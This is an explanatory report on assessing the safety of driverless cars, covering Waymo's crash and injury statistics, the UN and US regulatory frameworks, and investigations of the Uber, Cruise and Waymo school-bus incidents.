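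They take such scenarios from hazard analyses and records of real crashes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), for example, examines the order of events in crashes of self-driving test cars as a source of test scenarios. Track tests use the real car, including its brakes and sensors, but they are slow, and engineers cannot use them to stage a motorway pile-up. In simulation, engineers can run thousands of variations overnight, for example with the child running faster or the road wet.

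Waymo used simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen to its own cars. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that killed those people, but the study provides no evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because it included only crashes between human drivers.

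Simulation results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate. The basic check is to run the same scenario on a track and in the simulator and see whether the car brakes at the same moment and stops in the same place. Engineers also need to check that the simulated cameras and radar make realistic errors, since a detector that receives perfect images will look better than it is. People are even harder to simulate than sensors. If simulated cyclists always swerve out of the way, software that cuts in front of them will seem safe. Even with a perfect simulator, engineers can't turn the pass rate into a crash rate unless they know how often each scenario occurs on the road.

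Journalists and investors have often used another measure, the number of times a test driver takes over or the system hands back control, which are called disengagements. California has long required companies that test with human drivers to report them. A low count can result from good driving, but a company can also get one by testing on empty suburban roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. The same software also looks worse with a cautious driver who takes over just to be safe than with a careless one who fails to take over when necessary.

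It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) simulated this for 6.1 million miles driven with trained drivers at the wheel, and counted the simulated collisions alongside real ones. The data was sufficient to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, which are frequent, but not in severe ones.

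Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they also provide evidence faster. But a developer who uses them to estimate a crash rate has to assume that driverless cars have about as many near misses per crash as human drivers do, which may not be true.

### Comparing like with like

A page on the website of UL, the organisation behind the safety-case standard UL 4600, still lists crash rates of 9.1 per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional cars. These figures come from a 2015 study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, and the self-driving crashes involved Google's early test cars. Kalra and Paddock count 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles for that fleet, seven of them too minor to require reporting to California's motor vehicle department. Counting only the other four gives a rate of about three per million miles.

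The units also differ, because the 4.1 is a number of crashes and the 9.1 is a number of cars involved in crashes. Waymo explains the difference with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the comparable human figure is above seven. The 2015 comparison was a reasonable first attempt with very little data, but it provides almost no evidence about robotaxis in 2026.

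A better comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that American law requires operators to file. These include even the slightest bump, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent of the crashes.

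On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

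The results vary widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash-rate reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'. The Austin result may rest on rather few miles, because the data end in 2024 and Austin is one of Waymo's newer cities, but it is a reason not to assume a good record in one city will carry over to the next.

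### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons of their own. The main peer-reviewed one is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The human benchmark came from police crash records and mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists reductions of 85 per cent in suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent in pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent in crashes at intersections. The serious-injury figure had a wide margin of error because it was based on a handful of crashes.

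The company now publishes updated figures using the same methods. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The rates below are per million miles. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures, and it treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Crashes that involved | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
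| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is so large that the range is far from zero even with so few Waymo crashes. For injuries of any kind, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

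Waymo's cars do very well at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404, and in single-vehicle crashes, with two against 72. They do least well in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so someone else probably hit the robotaxi in most of these. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang warns that a car that brakes abruptly would be hit more often, which would make this ratio look better, but found no sign of this in the data.

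### Can anyone trust the company's figures?

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. The reports are compulsory, the road safety regulator can investigate gaps, and Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to repeat the calculation. But outsiders depend on the company's descriptions of each crash. Jang had a language model read the operators' accounts without the data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed the automated car hitting something, but the model classified only seven that way. Of the crashes in which an airbag went off, 18 per cent looked too minor for the police because the account omitted the airbag. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of account, so they may have missed some crashes too. If they had missed half, Waymo's rate would still be 37 per cent below the human one.

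Insurance claims are a useful check because the injured party makes them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. The study found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than among drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance.

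Waymo's results also depend on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury crash rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Both adjustments are sensible, but both also make Waymo look better. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 6.71. Critics might reasonably question that benchmark, which is over three times the one for Phoenix, but Waymo's San Francisco rate is only about a third of the Phoenix benchmark.

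A tougher test would compare Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate those drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This is true, but it means the figures compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk ones, and don't show whether its cars are safer than a careful driver.

Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven few miles so far, so some problems will never show up in it. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because some had entered closed motorway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

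Robotaxis also often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in the share of crashes that injure someone. It explains much less of the difference in injury crashes per mile. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and none of them led to an injury, even to a pedestrian, the injury-crash rate for the other half would be double the overall rate, or about 1.35 per million miles. That is still 64 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo adds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set them off show a similar reduction.

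Waymo's cars can also get advice from a person at a remote centre when the software has trouble with a situation. Waymo replies that an outside auditor has approved the arrangement and that the crash rates measure the service as it actually runs. That is a fair answer as long as people understand that the rates reflect the software and its human helpers together. They don't show how the cars would perform if the helpers were overwhelmed or the network failed.

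Software changes are a more serious problem, because the rule of three assumes that the system being tested stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, and argues that splitting them would leave too few in each group. The trend is reassuring, at least. Waymo's figures to March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles, and comparing the two sets of figures suggests that the rate in the following quarter was about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, lower than before. But an average can hide one bad version. If an update doubled the injury rate and Waymo withdrew it after a million miles, it would add less than one extra crash to the total.

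### What about deaths?

Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles early in July 2026. But Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries.

The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths, and a fleet 80 per cent safer than human drivers would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving that far without one. A single death raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles. Waymo's method counts every crash its cars are in, including those where a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

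The national death rate is also a crude benchmark for robotaxis. It includes deaths on motorways and country roads, and deaths among motorcyclists, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If those deaths were left out, the distance required under the rule of three would be roughly 470 million miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026, which is too few to tell whether a fleet with fewer deaths was safer or just lucky.

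The reduction in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths too, since the same crashes tend to cause both. But it doesn't rule out a rare kind of failure that is usually fatal.

### Other fleets

None of this evidence shows whether other companies' cars are safe. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared two driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since left the robotaxi business, had a much higher rate than the human drivers over about three-quarters of a million miles. A regulator who had judged Cruise by Waymo's record would have badly underestimated Cruise's crash rate.

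Most other operators don't publish their mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Jang instead compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for people. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes in nearly every version of the analysis. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars or people crash more often, and the data are mostly about Waymo. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes between 2021 and 2024 were Waymo's.

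For years Tesla has published how far its customers' cars travel between crashes with driver assistance switched on. A person is supposed to watch the road in those cars and corrects many of the software's mistakes, so the figures don't show how the software would drive alone. People also tend to use driver assistance on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile with or without it. A fair comparison would need the number of miles Tesla's cars drive with nobody supervising, broken down by city and type of road, and a record of every crash on those miles.

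Teoh and colleagues doubt that researchers can keep reading crash descriptions one by one as fleets grow, and they identify ways to improve how crash and mileage data are collected nationally. The simplest improvement would be for regulators to require every operator that must report crashes to report its mileage too.

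## What does the law require before and after a driverless car goes on the road?

Crash records like Waymo's build up only once the cars are in service, so a government that wants to check a driverless car beforehand needs other evidence. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where several dozen governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted the first international rules on what that evidence should be. They cover automation levels 3 to 5 and rely heavily on safety cases and on monitoring after release. The United States helped write them, but its own law instead has manufacturers certify that their cars meet measurable standards and recall them when something goes wrong.

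### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum adopted two parallel texts because its members belong to two different treaties.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Typical members | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, Canada, China |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into its own law |
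| Approvals | Each country accepts the others' | Each country decides how to check |

A car approved in one country under the 1958 agreement can go on sale in another without a second approval (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The GTR is closer to a shared template. Its signatories are expected to start turning it into national rules. But a country that decides it can't do so may give written notice of the reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its regulations.

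Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

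Mutual recognition makes the first approval very important, because other countries accept it even if the authority made a mistake. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether countries that merely accept an approval also need the expertise that the regulation requires of approval authorities. Britain replied that only the authority granting the approval needs it, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had a similar worry about draft EU rules. It considers an audit insufficient to show that a car will obey another country's traffic laws, and wants authorities to check this on that country's roads.

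### What the company has to show

Before approving a robotaxi, the authority assesses the company as well as the car. The company needs a safety management system, meaning the organisation, procedures and audits it uses to find and control risk throughout the product's life. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company must examine the system periodically, and its obligations also apply to suppliers. This approach suits software that will change many times after approval, because the authority can't retest every version but can check that the company does.

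The weakness is that a company's documents are easier to inspect than its everyday practice. One proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would remove a sentence about actively developing and maintaining competence through structured training and focus instead on whether the company has training plans and maintains them. A company could then meet the guidance with a good plan even if its staff were badly trained.

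The company must also describe the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, known as its operational design domain. These include the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Within these conditions, the automated driving system (ADS) must obey traffic law and respond to anything relevant to driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes typical requirements from the January 2026 draft, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

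A car that can't continue has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. At level 3, it can also hand over to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ETSC, have already proposed stricter rules for this handover. The car would suspend any film it is showing as soon as the handover begins and reduce its own control gradually, and it could take back full control if the person wasn't driving safely.

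Evidence that the robotaxi can do all this comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company must show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits, and the authority may demand demonstrations or further tests. The safety case combines the evidence into one argument. Unlike UL 4600, Regulation 185 requires the company to submit its safety case to the authority.

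The car must carry a data recorder. The rules contain few numbers, some of which are in the technical annexes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists two from a May 2026 proposal. One was a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, roughly half what a car can manage in an emergency stop on a dry road. The other was the period for recording images, from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. For the night-time robotaxi, such images could show investigators whether a pedestrian had been in plain view.

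Once the service is running, the company must promptly report critical events to the authority, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications as reportable. The company must also be able to switch the driving system off remotely and keep it off until the company is authorised to restart it. The rules are written on the assumption that cars don't learn on the road in a way that changes their driving, so the software should stay the same between updates.

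In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It also suggested considering new requirements for what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive, which matters for any service that relies on remote staff. Another British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers letting a supplier get a driving system approved separately from the cars that will use it. This would avoid repeated assessments, but the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible.

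A guidance document went to the forum in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). The working group expects to finish at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

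### How safe does the car have to be?

The rules require a driverless car to be free from "unreasonable risk" and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. This is much the same as intolerable risk, and it doesn't specify a limit that engineers can use. SAE International has proposed guidance for problems that appear after release. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. For example, a robotaxi that very occasionally drives through a red light might pose an unreasonable risk, even if one that often stops too far from the kerb might not.

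A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average of all drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's published comparisons use all drivers, so even its record doesn't directly show that its cars meet the UN level.

The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. Each company chooses how to determine and apply that concept, and must explain its method. It might model a reference driver and ask whether that driver would have avoided a particular crash. Or it might identify what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars, and show that its software does the same. The guidance does not favor either approach.

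Researchers are trying to make the idea measurable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a type of study in which experts record their opinions of how well a person is driving. Engineers can use these judgements to work out acceptable ranges for how the car relates to its surroundings, such as its distance from the vehicle ahead. But what counts as good driving differs between Europe's countries and driving cultures, and covering the large variety of scenarios would need far more of these studies.

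An older UN rule shows what a numerical pass mark looks like. Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. If a slower vehicle cuts in and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

```
TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35
```

TTC is the time to collision in seconds if neither vehicle changes speed, and v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is going 6 metres per second faster than the vehicle cutting in, the limit is 0.85 seconds, or a gap of 5.1 metres. With a larger gap, the car has to avoid the crash, which anyone with a test track can check.

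A formula works for a cut-in on a motorway because there are few variables. In a city, a robotaxi may meet a child behind a van, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a cyclist carrying a ladder. Regulators would need a formula for each of these, and for situations nobody has thought of. They can't use one overall crash rate either, because a company can't measure the rate of deaths before release. This is probably why the rules have so few pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

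### Why American law has trouble with safety cases

In the United States, NHTSA issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set measurable requirements, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. The brake standard for cars, for instance, requires them to stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres, with no more than 500 newtons of force on the pedal. NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test.

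No federal standard tests how well software drives. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard without any federal official examining how it drives, although some states, including California, require permits.

Vehicles without those controls face a different obstacle, because nobody can perform the brake test as written on a vehicle with no pedal, however good its brakes are. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, builds such a vehicle and obtained an exemption from NHTSA in July 2026. The law allows an applicant to argue, among other grounds, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and it caps most exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, which would remove an obstacle for companies like Zoox but would not add a test of the software.

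Much of the federal control comes after sale. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer doesn't. This applies even if the vehicle met every standard. The statute defines motor vehicle safety partly as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, the same vague phrase the UN rules use, and NHTSA can apply it to software that misjudges the road.

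NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and it revised the order in 2026. Much of the independent evidence about Waymo comes from these reports. The UN list also includes emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain, which may reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

NHTSA can't easily turn a safety case into a standard, because a 1966 statute requires standards to be "stated in objective terms". In a 1972 case brought by Chrysler, a federal appeals court took this to mean that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must come from instruments rather than someone's opinion. The court sent back part of a standard for airbags and similar restraints because NHTSA hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. A safety case is a long written argument, so it has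 little chance of meeting a requirement that ruled out a loosely specified dummy. Two competent assessors could read the same safety case and disagree, and a company certifying its own car couldn't know in advance which of them NHTSA would side with.

NHTSA could avoid part of this problem by requiring only that a safety case exist and contain certain sections. Compliance would be easy to verify, but a safety case could contain every required section and still make a bad argument.

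The agency is trying two other approaches. One is a planned rule on "behavioral competencies" (RIN 2127-AM99), meaning particular driving skills, such as yielding to a pedestrian. Some of these skills could be checked in repeatable tests with dummies and fixed speeds. The other is voluntary guidance, which doesn't have to be objective because nobody has to follow it. NHTSA opened a docket for comments on the guidance on 31 July 2026 and is due to close it a year later. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance, so American companies may end up with official advice that resembles the UN rules.

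Congress could go further, because the 1966 requirement limits only the standards that NHTSA writes. A bill on driverless trucks would require a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. It was still before Congress when Sidley described it that spring.

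### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they combine the two approaches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. It also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that companies and authorities should use, and criteria for judging the results of simulations. A company has to argue that its car is free from unreasonable risk, but it can't choose all the tests. The regulation remains in force, and an amendment in March 2026 added specifications for automated valet parking. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system.

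Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, whose report led to the Act, had consulted on this standard and two alternatives: being safer than the average human driver, and being as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault. Some of those consulted thought all three standards were too low.

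Most of the British system isn't in operation yet. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, writes that the government still has to produce secondary legislation on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, while the Act provides licensing and enforcement.

China helped lead work on the GTR. In January 2026 its representative told UN colleagues that China's national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to suit the country's regulatory system. The extra detail could make the Chinese rules easier to enforce consistently, but it could also mean that a safety case accepted in Europe isn't enough in China. Carmakers hoped the international rules would prevent this kind of fragmentation.

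### Should regulators rely on tests or arguments?

There is a strong practical case for measurable tests. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), who include engineers and a lawyer, write that rules must give companies enough legal certainty without overregulating them, and mention concrete metrics and checklists as one way to do this. With measurable tests, every company faces the same requirement, an authority with a small staff can enforce it, and a car that hits the test dummy fails no matter how persuasive its engineers are.

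Tests are much better at showing that a car is dangerous than that it is safe. If the night-time robotaxi stops for a dummy in 20 runs out of 20, the statistics behind the rule of three show with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail in fewer than about 14 per cent of such runs. Simulation allows far more runs, but the result then depends on the simulator. Companies can also prepare for a test they know is coming. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. A company could make a learned driving model look better than it is without cheating, by training it heavily on the published scenarios.

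A safety case can cover situations that no official has written a test for, and the company has to justify its choice of tests. But the result depends on the assessor's skill. An authority with few specialists may have trouble challenging a company that knows far more about its own software. Two companies can also define a careful driver differently and both gain approval. ETSC found such a gap in the draft EU rules, which required cars to anticipate danger but didn't explicitly include anticipation among the test parameters.

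The EU's mix of fixed tests and a safety case seems better than either alone, because the tests can rule out cars that fail in familiar situations and the safety case can cover the rest. Safety performance indicators could also make the safety case easier to enforce. If the robotaxi company's safety case assumes that its cars will detect a pedestrian too late no more than once in a million encounters, the authority could make that figure a condition of approval and suspend the service if the cars exceed it. The authority wouldn't have to find a single figure that suits every shuttle, lorry and robotaxi.

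## What have failures on the road revealed about the standards?

American investigators and regulators have documented four failures of automated cars in particular detail. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged another along the street in 2023. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and into closed motorway lanes in 2026. No part broke in any of these cases, so the standards for faulty electronics were little help. Safety depended on whether engineers had foreseen the situation and, if they hadn't, on whether the company noticed and reported the problem.

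### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo with one operator at the wheel, was approaching at about 45 miles an hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

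| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Not moving or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
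| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. As a result, it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she was walking across the road. The design also didn't account for jaywalkers.

A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that the car could still have stopped when it was 2.6 seconds from impact. It was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 to stop, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer stop within those limits, and Uber's emergency procedure began. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. It didn't alert the operator when that second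 began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests.

The operator was supposed to be the backup, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, rarely checked recordings of them, and had no staff with a background in safety management. People quickly lose attention when they supervise automation, so a design that relied this heavily on the operator needed much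 better safeguards.

ISO 21448 deals with this kind of misjudgement, but even its preliminary version didn't appear until 2019. Engineers shouldn't need a standard, though, to foresee that someone will cross a road in the wrong place. The lack of a safety management system mattered more, because such a system would have made someone responsible for asking what happens when the software misjudges a situation and the operator isn't looking.

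Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when this would only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again, put a second operator back in the car and planned a safety management system. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate them. In 2026 NHTSA was still drafting its voluntary guidance, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

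### When pulling over does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Cruise describes the second collision as unavoidable. But the robotaxi's software then misclassified that collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, though she survived.

The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the dragging to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

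Pulling over is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it makes sense after a scrape with another car. The Cruise crash shows that developers need to analyse this manoeuvre for hazards like any other. UL 4600 is full of prompts like "What if someone is under the car?" A cautious developer might also keep the car where it is after any contact with a person until a human has checked, so that the decision to move depends less on software that may have just misread the crash.

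Cruise also had a duty to tell regulators what had happened. It said it tried to send them a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). That explanation appears in an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found no intentional deception. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention those at General Motors.

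Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025) mentions that Cruise later paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted that it had tried to sway NHTSA's inquiry with a false report. This admission is much better evidence than the law firm's finding. California had suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, and General Motors shut down the robotaxi service. Losing the permit probably did far more than the fine to persuade other companies to be candid.

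### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving on too early. The company explains the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

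Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Each feature was sensible on its own, but the combination was dangerous because a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of its way.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, and opened an investigation on 17 October. That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while looking into a rise in such events, which is how safety performance indicators are supposed to work. The company began sending a fix to its fleet on 5 November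 and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Regression testing should have caught this failure before release. In these tests, engineers repeat old tests on each new version to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A stopped school bus is easy to stage on a test track, and every American learner driver is expected to know about it, unlike a bus that bends in the middle. Waymo's account doesn't make clear whether its tests missed the situation or the software behaved differently in tests than on the road.

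Incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Senator Edward Markey (2026) has urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely.

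On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district counted 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street.

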